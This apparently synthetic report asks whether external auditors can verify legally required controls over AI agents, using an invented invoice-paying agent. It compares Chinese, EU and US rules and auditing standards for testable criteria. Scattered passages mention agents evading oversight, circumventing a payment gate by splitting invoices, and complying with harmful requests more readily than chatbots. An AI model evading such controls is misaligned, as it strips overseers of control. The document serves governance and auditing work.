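# Can external auditors verify legally required controls over AI agents?

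## Controls over AI agents and what it means to audit them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems. Companies use agents for research, software development and customer service, and governments have begun to require controls over them. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to limit an agent to authorised actions. An external auditor here means a party independent of the company that tests its claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Any company can say that it has controls, but it is less clear whether an external auditor can confirm this.

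### What an agent is, and why its actions need controls

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers add tools, a memory and the code that connects them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these additions scaffolding. The scaffolding lets the system plan, act, take in the result and act again with much less human help. A tool call is a request from the model to outside software, for example to look up a supplier or send a payment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, quotes a similar European Union definition, in which agentic AI works towards goals rather than isolated tasks and does so without step-by-step instructions.

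*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to select the 30 widely used products it documents. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level objective (in practice, make at least three tool calls unaided), change things in its environment, and adapt to new tasks. The definition used here omits the last requirement because it would exclude a program that only pays invoices, even though that program moves money.

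A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its answer, for instance by running malicious code that the model wrote. That person has at least a chance to notice the mistake first. Staufer and colleagues point out that agents can do the damage directly. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that once a system can delete files, send messages and issue payments, its failures are no longer only problems of content. A filter that screens text for harmful content would miss most of these failures. An instruction to pay an invoice reads the same whether or not the payment is proper, and a false payee or a missing approval would show up in other records.

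The models may also behave worse as agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a growing number of incidents with agents and cites several studies which found that models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots. If that holds generally, an auditor can learn little about an agent from the developer's safety tests of a chatbot that runs on the same model.

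### An invented agent that pays invoices

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent makes 100,000 tool calls a month, many of which move no money because it also has to open emails and look up orders. A fault on one call in 10,000 would occur about ten times a month. The agent may pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros without approval, but needs an employee to approve larger ones. It may never change a supplier's bank details, because anyone who gets a new account number into the supplier register receives every later payment to that supplier. These permissions and limits make up the agent's authorised scope, which is the set of actions the company permits it to take and resources it permits it to use.

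*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system with four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and credentials and handles approvals. E is the environment, here the supplier register, the ledger and the bank. U is the user or institution that delegates authority, here the company. The suppliers are not in any of the four parts, although a misdirected payment hurts them too.

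A company can put a control in any of these parts, and the choice affects how an auditor can test it. The company could write the ban on changing bank details into the agent's instructions, in which case the ban depends on the model following them. Or it could give the agent credentials that lack permission to change bank details, so that the ban no longer depends on the model's behaviour. An auditor can test the credentials by trying to change bank details with them. To test the instruction, the auditor has to find out how often the model departs from it, under conditions that nobody can list in full.

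### Five functions

The controls that governments ask for serve five functions. Detection means noticing an improper action or an attempt at one, such as when a monitor flags a payment for goods that nobody ordered. Intervention means interrupting an agent while it is working, such as when an employee sees it paying the same invoice repeatedly and stops it. Blocking means preventing an action from taking effect, without anyone having to watch. For example, a supplier register might reject every request from an agent to overwrite an account number.

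Recovery means correcting an improper action after it has gone through, for example by getting a duplicate payment back from the supplier or restoring the correct account number from a backup. Retained human authority means that people keep the final say and can use it. For example, an employee who receives an invoice for 7,200 euros must be able to find out what it is for and refuse it.

This last function is easy to claim on weak evidence. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Approval steps have a similar weakness. Staufer and colleagues found that in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A business using such a product could truthfully say that it had an approval step even if some of its agents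 ran without approval.

The vocabulary is not yet settled. Nian and colleagues use "detecting" to mean inspecting code and configuration before deployment, and "recovering" to mean piecing together evidence afterwards. In this report, detection concerns the agent's actions, and recovery means repairing their effects.

### What an audit is

An audit starts with a claim, for example a company's claim that its agent paid no invoice above 5,000 euros in September without an employee's approval. The auditor then needs a criterion for judging the claim, which must specify who may approve, whether approval must come before payment, and how to treat an invoice in dollars. The auditor examines evidence, such as the payment records and the corresponding approvals, and reaches a conclusion that people outside the company can rely on.

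The New Zealand External Reporting Board's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014), its text of an international standard, describes the auditor's task in general terms. The auditor seeks evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and expresses a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the matter. In an attestation engagement, the company or another party measures the matter and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does both.

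Nian and colleagues use "auditing" more narrowly, to mean reconstructing what an agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An audit of controls requires that work but must also check whether the controls work, because an agent may stay within its limits all month without a working control.

Capability evaluation, which measures what a model or system can do, is one of several activities that resemble an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of AI systems and the organisations running them, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may use both. But even if a capability evaluation shows that the invoice agent reads amounts off scanned pages very accurately, the company may still have no approval gate.

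In an internal review, a company's own staff may run the same tests as an outsider, but they lack independence. Brundage and colleagues say this matters because close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts and because a company that wants to release a product puts pressure on the people who must approve it. The work still has some use to an outsider. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, lets auditors use the work of internal staff to an extent that depends on their competence and objectivity. Auditors should not use the work of people whose objectivity is low, however competent they are.

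A government inspector can usually use legal powers to compel a company to hand over documents. An auditor works under an engagement and has a weaker remedy. If the company restricts the scope of the work, the PCAOB requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues therefore present auditing as a complement to regulation and internal safety work, not a replacement for either.

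Paid outside testing is not always an audit either. XRB does not count consulting as assurance. It also excludes agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the practitioner agree on the tests beforehand and the practitioner reports findings without a conclusion. HubSpot had outside specialists try to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results, so outsiders can learn very little about any control beyond the fact that a test took place.

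The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers developers of the most capable models, not companies that only deploy them, such as the one in the example. They add that an audit of a deploying company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system. That seems right when a control depends on the model following an instruction, but it is much less persuasive when the agent's credentials don't permit a change, since the register would reject the change whichever model requested it.

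### Design, operation and the strength of a conclusion

A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its aim when working as described. The approval gate lacks this if it holds every payment above 5,000 euros but the agent can settle a 9,000-euro invoice in two payments of 4,500 without the company's approval. Suppose the company fixes the design by adding up all payments on an invoice, but an engineer later switches the gate off for a weekend to clear a backlog. The control then lacks operating effectiveness, because it did not work as described throughout the period audited, even though its design is sound.

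The PCAOB has auditors test both. Its standard concerns financial reporting and leads to an opinion as of one date, so it can serve only as a model for agents, but much of its reasoning carries over. The standard ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily yield, from least to most: asking the staff, observing operations, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking the staff is never enough on its own. For the invoice agent, an auditor could perform the control again by applying the 5,000-euro rule to a set of payments and comparing the results with what the gate did. Tests spread over a longer period give more evidence.

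According to the standard, it also generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. With the ban on changing bank details, for example, a single change by the agent shows that the block does not always hold, but a year without one could mean either that the block held or that the agent never tried. Under the PCAOB's rules, the severity of a weakness likewise depends on what could get past the control, not on whether anything has.

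That standard also does not require a control to work without any deviation to count as effective. This tolerance suits a rule where one missed approval, on an invoice of 5,100 euros, does little harm, but it fits badly with a rule that contains the word "never". The auditor and the company therefore have to agree before the test on how many deviations, if any, the criterion allows.

An auditor usually gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, as XRB defines it, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, for example that the approval gate operated effectively from January to June. Limited assurance rests on less work and leaves a higher risk, so the auditor reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the gate had failed. The definitions set no percentage for either level and leave much to professional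 judgement, though even limited assurance must raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. Readers can easily mistake a limited assurance conclusion for a positive opinion that the gate worked. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem, the expectations gap between what the public believes audits guarantee and what auditors undertake to do.

The same paper proposes a separate scale for developers, with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks to a few months of work on a particular system. The two highest are meant to deal with deliberate deception by the company but, according to the paper, were not yet feasible in January 2026. At the lower levels, an auditor can find honest mistakes but is less likely to find fraud. The same limit applies to the invoice agent if the auditor's only evidence is records the company selects.

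### The question

Outsiders have had little information with which to judge controls over AI agents. Staufer and colleagues, whose data run to 31 December 2025, found documented ways to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products they studied. They found documented third-party testing for only 3, and no information about such testing for 23. They relied on public material and developers' corrections and ran no experiments, so their figures describe only what was disclosed. A company may have a working stop control it never documented, or document one that doesn't work. Zhu and Cai, whose review covers literature up to the end of August 2026, found that the growth in agents' capabilities was better documented than recovery, authorisation or independent verification. Their review is selective, so it cannot show how common this gap is.

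An auditor needs to know which of the five functions an outsider can verify, how strongly, and with what evidence. Zhu and Cai use "verify" to mean checking against evidence from outside the model's own account. For example, an employee's own entry approving a payment, made in a system that the invoice agent cannot write to, is evidence of the approval, whereas the agent's report of it is only a claim. Strength means reasonable or limited assurance, and it also matters whether the conclusion covers only the design of a control or its operation as well. The answer may differ across the five functions. An auditor can attempt a forbidden change to a supplier's bank details and see whether the register blocks it, but no comparable test will show whether an employee who approved 300 invoices in a day considered any of them.

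## What current rules require, and how binding they are

One Chinese policy document, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, names all five functions. The internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC), the state planning commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued it on 8 May 2026. It defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, which is broad enough to include an agent that pays invoices.

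### China's Implementation Opinions

Item 2 covers the first four functions. It calls for tools such as behavioural anomaly detection, and for a better ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from agents' non-compliant behaviour. (Sinocism, a newsletter on China, prints the Chinese wording beside an English translation.) The item appears under a heading on toolchains for developers, in a part of the document about the industry's technical foundations, so it is closer to a research and development goal than to a duty on a company that runs an agent. It sets no detection rate or stopping time, and it does not specify whether "non-compliant" means contrary to law, to the company's rules or to the user's instructions.

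Item 6 covers human authority, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes an unofficial translation of the whole document. The item calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved to users, decisions that need a user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

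The invoice agent's permissions fit this scheme well. Only people may change a supplier's bank details, an employee must authorise a 7,200-euro invoice, and the agent may pay a 300-euro invoice alone. But item 6 doesn't specify which kinds of decision belong in each category, or who decides that. It is also unclear what ultimate authority would mean for the 300-euro payment. The company might need to be able to refuse the payment beforehand, or it might be enough that it can withdraw the agent's permission afterwards.

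Under item 11, regulators would decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and key industries, and would apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. Lower-risk fields such as office work would rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An invoice agent does office work but also moves money, and Geopolitechs expects requirements to get stricter the closer an agent gets to finance.

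Item 12 promotes third-party testing of agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance, partly to help users choose between products. Such a test could show that a product has an approval gate, but not that a particular company kept it switched on.

### Whether the Opinions bind companies

Official descriptions suggest that the Opinions are policy rather than law. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the central government carries on its website, calls them "implementation guidelines". The translated text contains no commencement date and no penalties. Under its closing part, the three issuing bodies are to coordinate with other authorities, refine supporting policies and monitor progress. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, also describes the Opinions as a policy document. China's Administrative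 Penalty Law supports this reading, because it allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties. A regulator therefore could not fine a company merely for falling short of item 2 or item 6.

Some secondary accounts use stronger language. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* says the guidelines "mandate human oversight". Others call the Opinions enforceable from July 2026, a date with no basis in the text. They may be confusing the Opinions with another set of guidelines, on security for organisations that deploy or use agents, which a national standards committee issued on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*).

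Other laws still apply when a Chinese company's agent misbehaves. The Mondaq commentary notes that payments an agent makes on a company's behalf can lead to disputes over the agent's authority and over failed internal controls. A company may lose such a dispute if it cannot prove who authorised the action.

### What China has added since May

On 14 September 2026 the Chinese government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which identifies risks and recommends measures against them. This version pays closer attention to agents than earlier versions did. Its agent risks include excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*, an Azerbaijani news report. The framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework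 covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), described it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Regulators could therefore use it when inspecting a company that has no legal duty to adopt it.

A notice that MIIT published on 6 November has more force but is narrower, covering phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with preinstalled agents. IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* describes the notice's four tasks, and much of the wording is mandatory. Manufacturers must have the agent's compatibility with the device verified during the tests for a network access licence. After the licence is granted, they must keep the device consistent, report major changes and retest. When they add or upgrade an agent through an online update, they must submit a plan and later a report, and may formally offer the service only after an expert assessment.

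The notice also contains a rule on blocking agents from apps that is unusually easy to test. App developers are to declare by electronic signature whether they agree to agents using their apps, and an agent may not force its way into an app without that agreement. A tester could install an app whose developer has not agreed, instruct the agent to use it and watch what happens. The rule has no exceptions that would require a judgement about degree. However, it would not apply to the invoice agent, which runs in a company's accounts department, not on a consumer device.

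宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reported in July that the standards authority had approved a project for a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. The standard is to cover agents offered to the public and to turn broad safety limits into technical requirements that testers can check. The official project list, *《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准制修订计划汇总表*, makes the CAC responsible and gives a project period of 18 months, so the work should finish around the beginning of 2028 if it keeps to schedule. Until then, the project shows what regulators intend but gives auditors no requirement to test against.

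China has also issued seven standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放* (2026) describes them as guidance standards. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) reports that the market regulator plans to make the identity-code standard mandatory in due course and is speeding up work on standards for auditing agents. An identity code can help an auditor trace which agent sent a payment, but it doesn't prevent the payment.

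In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary convention on agents. It calls for monitoring, behavioural controls and a "circuit breaker" for abnormal behaviour (崔, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, 2026), and for users to keep final control over important matters (联合早报, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*, 2026). A Tencent vice-president told 崔 that the company's approach lets people monitor, intervene in and stop agents throughout, and automatically intercepts high-risk operations. These claims are specific enough for an auditor to examine, but no law requires Tencent to have them examined.

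The ethical guidelines for intelligent robots that China's Ministry of Science and Technology released at the end of November are more explicit about stopping a system. People must be able to pause, adjust or terminate it and take over control, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. The guidelines cover robot research and development, so they do not extend this requirement to software agents.

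### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its detailed duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, but the company in the example would probably come under these duties if it also had its agent filter job applications.

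Article 14 covers how high-risk systems are designed. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name.

- Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools.
- Paragraph 2 gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
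- Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
- Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene or halt it in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.
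- Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 contains a number. An auditor can check whether a stop procedure exists, but the article sets no maximum time for it to take effect. "Safe state" also needs interpretation. If someone stops an agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment in the ledger, the company could later pay the same invoice twice, so a safe halt would have to deal with that unfinished work.

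Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions (paragraph 1) and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (paragraph 2). It keeps its other legal duties and its freedom to organise its own resources (paragraph 3). It must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative (paragraph 4).

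Paragraph 5 comes closest to a duty to intervene. Deployers must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. They must also report serious incidents, and paragraph 6 requires them to keep logs. The remaining paragraphs cover informing workers (7), registration by public authorities (8), data protection assessments (9), retrospective biometric identification by the police (10), informing people affected by decisions (11) and cooperation with authorities (12).

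An auditor can check some of Article 26's requirements from documents, since a company can produce the name of the person responsible for oversight, a training record and a job description. These documents are less useful for establishing whether that person has the "authority" the article requires. An employee who needs a manager's agreement to stop the agent has much less authority than one who can stop it immediately, but both might have the same job title.

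Neither article yet applied to high-risk systems in early December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). From those dates, breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies. Technical standards written to support the Act may supply some of the missing detail. If the EU formally recognises such a standard, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

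Policy researchers disagree about how well the Act fits agents. The Future Society, a policy organisation, argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the Act applies to agents, although its drafters did not design it with them in mind. The Act's wording supports the claim that it applies. It defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and Article 14 ties human oversight measures to the level of autonomy.

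The objections are about how to apply those words. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, but the same general-purpose agent can pay invoices and rank job applicants. Article 25 partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This works when the deployer decides to make the change, but less well when an agent takes up a new kind of task, such as ranking applicants, while pursuing a broad goal that nobody thought of as recruitment.

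Overseeing "output" is also harder with agents, because an agent's output may be an action that has already taken effect, whereas a recruiter can disregard a ranking before acting on it. An agent making 100,000 tool calls a month averages more than two a minute, day and night, so a person with a stop button will often be too late to prevent the first improper action. It seems that the Act covers agents in high-risk uses, but that Article 14 alone doesn't settle when a person must be able to step in. The article also leaves out many agents that can cause financial loss.

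### Frontier developers and US federal texts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

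The statute lets the developer set most of the levels but then requires it to follow what it has written. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Auditors will therefore often find a usable criterion in the developer's own framework. A promise to "monitor agents appropriately" would give an auditor little to test compared with a promise to halt internal use whenever a monitor fails, so a developer who expects scrutiny has some reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

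SB 53 also concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading its developer's or user's control, or committing theft without meaningful human oversight. Even a large invoice fraud would normally fall far below that threshold, and the duty would in any case rest on the model's developer, not on the company paying its suppliers.

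On 16 October 2026, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published more detailed guidance, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agencies' term). Operators should define each agent's intended scope and plant canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gained access outside its bounds. They should have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for monitor failures. Before restarting agents, they should confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also recommend bringing in independent external auditors. The practices are not intended for an invoice agent in everyday use, but a company could adopt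 several of them with little change.

The proposed US AI Agent Accountability Act is not law, so companies may choose whether to prepare for it, and auditors cannot report a breach of it.

### The five functions compared

In the table, "no level" means a text names a capability or measure without specifying how well or how quickly it must work. A dash means the provisions described above contain no specific requirement for that function.

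| Text | Detection | Intervention | Blocking | Recovery | Retained human authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Implementation Opinions | Policy guidance; no level | Policy guidance; no level | Policy guidance; no level | Policy guidance; no level | Policy guidance: user has ultimate authority; no level |
| China: MIIT notice on devices | — | — | Mandatory wording in a ministry notice: no forced use of apps without the developer's agreement | — | — |
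| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Binding law: people can spot anomalies; no level | Binding law: stop procedure and duty to suspend use; no time limit | — | Binding law: people can reverse output; no level | Binding law: competent people with authority; two people for remote biometric identification |
| California: SB 53 (large frontier developers, catastrophic risk) | Binding law: framework covers identifying incidents; developer sets level | Binding law: framework covers responding to incidents; developer sets level | Binding law: framework covers mitigations; developer sets level | — | Binding law: framework covers models circumventing oversight; developer sets level |
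| US: NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Policy guidance: defined scope and canaries; no level | Policy guidance: shutdown policies; no level | Policy guidance: strict list of permitted network access | Policy guidance: check controls before restart; no level | Policy guidance: senior leaders approve start or restart; no level |
| US: AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposal; no duty in force | Proposal; no duty in force | Proposal; no duty in force | Proposal; no duty in force | Proposal; no duty in force |

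Framework 3.0 would add another row of policy guidance to the table, and the Chinese industry convention would add a row of voluntary promises. None of the binding entries covers the company with the invoice agent, so its auditor would have to take the criteria from elsewhere, such as the company's own payment policy, a customer contract, or the general law on accounting and internal control. The texts in the table can still help the auditor notice a missing function. For example, the company may have a careful rule for approving payments but no procedure for recovering a wrong payment.

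## Turning legal wording into a criterion an auditor can test

China's Implementation Opinions call for a better ability to block agents' non-compliant behaviour. From that phrase alone, one auditor might check that a company owns blocking software, while another might try to make the agent do something forbidden, and they could reach opposite verdicts on the same company. An auditable criterion is a requirement precise enough that two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. To turn a legal phrase into such a criterion, someone must specify seven things: the event that triggers the duty, the population of actions it covers, the required response, the threshold, the time limit, the evidence and the treatment of exceptions.

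### Working through "block non-compliant behaviour"

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants an auditor to confirm that it blocked non-compliant behaviour from January to June. It first needs a trigger, and the Opinions do not specify whose rules the behaviour must break. The company can use the agent's authorised scope. A request then counts as non-compliant if it would change a supplier's bank details or pay more than 5,000 euros on an invoice that no employee has approved. The company must also decide whether entering a new supplier's account number counts as a change. It probably should, because a thief could divert money by inventing a supplier as well as by entering a false account number. "The agent behaves suspiciously" would not work as a trigger, because the auditors would first have to agree on what looks suspicious.

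The population is every request of either kind that reaches the supplier register or the payment system from any credentials the agent uses. Most of the roughly 600,000 tool calls in the six months fall outside it. The population includes all the agent's credentials because, if the agent had a second login for urgent payments and the criterion named only the first, the test would miss forbidden changes made through the second.

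The required response is a refusal, not just an alert, so that the account number stays unchanged or the money stays in the company's account.

Two thresholds need precise definitions. The 5,000-euro limit needs rules for applying it, for instance that it covers the total paid on an invoice, including tax, and that the company converts foreign currencies at the European Central Bank's rate for the invoice date. The other threshold is the number of failures the criterion tolerates. It is zero for changes to bank details, which the agent may never make. For unapproved payments, the company and the auditor might agree to tolerate one in six months.

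To count as blocking, the refusal must come before the register saves the new account number or the bank receives the payment order. If the criterion instead gave the company an hour to undo the change, it would be a criterion for recovery.

The auditor can compare the employees' approvals with the register's change history and the bank's statements, neither of which the agent can alter. The agent may never have tried to change an account number, so the auditor should also attempt a large enough sample of changes with the agent's credentials, through each route into the register (such as the web form and the file upload).

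Exceptions need to be written into the criterion beforehand. The company may not want an employee to approve the same 6,000-euro electricity bill every month, so the criterion could allow a standing approval. It should also cover breakdowns, for example by requiring the agent's payments to stop whenever the approval system is down. If someone switches the approval gate off, any unapproved payments above the limit count as failures, however good the reason.

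A bad version of the criterion reads: "The company has blocking capability." A testable version might read:

> The supplier register and the payment system must block any request made with the agent's credentials to enter or change a supplier's bank details. They must also block any payment request from the agent that would bring the total paid on an invoice above 5,000 euros, unless an employee has already approved it. Both kinds of request must be blocked before they take effect. A standing approval counts if it names the supplier, a maximum amount and an expiry date. If the approval system is down, the agent's payments must stop. The company fails if even one prohibited change to bank details, or more than one payment lacking the required approval, goes through between 1 January and 30 June. The evidence is the register's change history, the bank's statements, the employees' approvals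 and the results of the auditor's own attempts to make prohibited requests.

A company could meet the first version by buying a filter and never switching it on.

### The tests for suitable criteria

Auditors already have tests for whether a criterion is good enough to use. New Zealand's text is based on *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, which the table applies to both versions.

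| Characteristic | "Has blocking capability" | The testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the result helps its users make decisions | Poor. A supplier cannot tell whether its account number is safe. | Good. A supplier learns whether the agent could redirect its payments. |
| Completeness: nothing is missing that could change those decisions | Poor. It leaves out what the company blocks, when and how reliably. | Partial. It leaves out false invoices below the limit. |
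| Reliability: different auditors get reasonably consistent results | Poor. Owning a filter and using one could both count. | Good. Both auditors would count the same failures. |
| Neutrality: the result is free from bias | Poor. Almost any product lets the company pass. | Fair. The company had a say in how many failures to tolerate. |
| Understandability: users can understand the result | Poor. Readers may think that the blocking works. | Good, provided that the report prints the criterion in full. |

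The standard also rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, so the first version fails. The second version is incomplete. If the agent pays 300 euros to a supplier that doesn't exist, it stays within both limits and the company still passes. The IAASB allows an auditor to report on only the part of a subject that has suitable criteria, but notes that the auditor may need to explain in the report that it doesn't cover the whole subject. An accurate title for the auditor's report would therefore be "controls over bank details and payment limits" rather than "blocking of non-compliant behaviour".

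ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that auditors test legal wording by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same matter could both count as properly prepared under the law. If they could, the law is probably too vague to use alone as a criterion. The Chinese wording fails this test because a company that blocks only illegal payments and one that blocks every breach of its payment policy could both claim to block "non-compliant behaviour".

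Choosing limited assurance doesn't solve the problem, because under ICAEW's guidance, criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. An auditor who discovers only after accepting the work that the criteria are unsuitable may have to give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one, depending on how serious the flaw is and whether it would mislead readers.

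### Who supplies the missing detail

Under the international standard, auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised expert body issued them after a transparent process and they are relevant to the report's users. Criteria can also come from an industry group or from the audited company, but the auditor may then need to do more work to check them.

In the EU, much of the detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still confidential and had not gone out for public comment. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and had arranged to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. The draft therefore gave auditors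 no public clause to quote or test, and they had only the wording of the AI Act. Article 14, for example, requires that a system can "come to a halt in a safe state", but an auditor can't test that without a time limit and a definition of "safe state".

A finished standard would not bind the company in the example, because its agent isn't high-risk, but the company could still use the standard's clauses on stopping and logging.

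The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (T/SIA 065-2025) is a group standard, which companies adopt voluntarily. Clause 5.4(a) requires an agent to operate, in translation, "only resources within the authorised scope". The standard doesn't define that scope, so an auditor can test this requirement only after the company has written the scope down. Other parts of the same clause require that users can review a record of the agent's operation, change or terminate its actions, and take over by hand. An auditor can check that these functions exist, but the standard doesn't specify which fields a record must contain or how quickly termination must work.

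Some of its other clauses are more exact. Clause 5.2(c) ties an agent's permissions to both a device and an account, and does not let them carry over to another device or account by default. A tester could log in on a second device and check whether the permissions carry over. Clause 4.5 bars agents from operations involving the user's property, and an annex gives payments and transfers as examples. This clause is also easy to test, but it would forbid the invoice agent from doing its job. The standard probably doesn't apply to that agent, since it covers only agents on phones, personal computers and wearables that work with third-party apps. The clause illustrates ISAE 3000's point that a criterion can suit one set of circumstances and not another.

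Singapore issued a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, describe the country's AI governance tools as nonbinding, so the framework would supply criteria only for a company that chose to adopt it. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including "interruptibility". An auditor can't test that principle without knowing who must be able to interrupt the agent and within how many seconds. Bengio and colleagues also note that practice is less mature for some principles than for others, especially where several agents interact. In those areas there may be no accepted threshold for an auditor to use.

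Where the law isn't specific enough, ICAEW has the audited company write a "basis of preparation", which explains how it has applied the law to itself and why. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the law and this document. The invoice company's own rule, "the agent may never change a supplier's bank details", is easier to test than any of the general requirements above.

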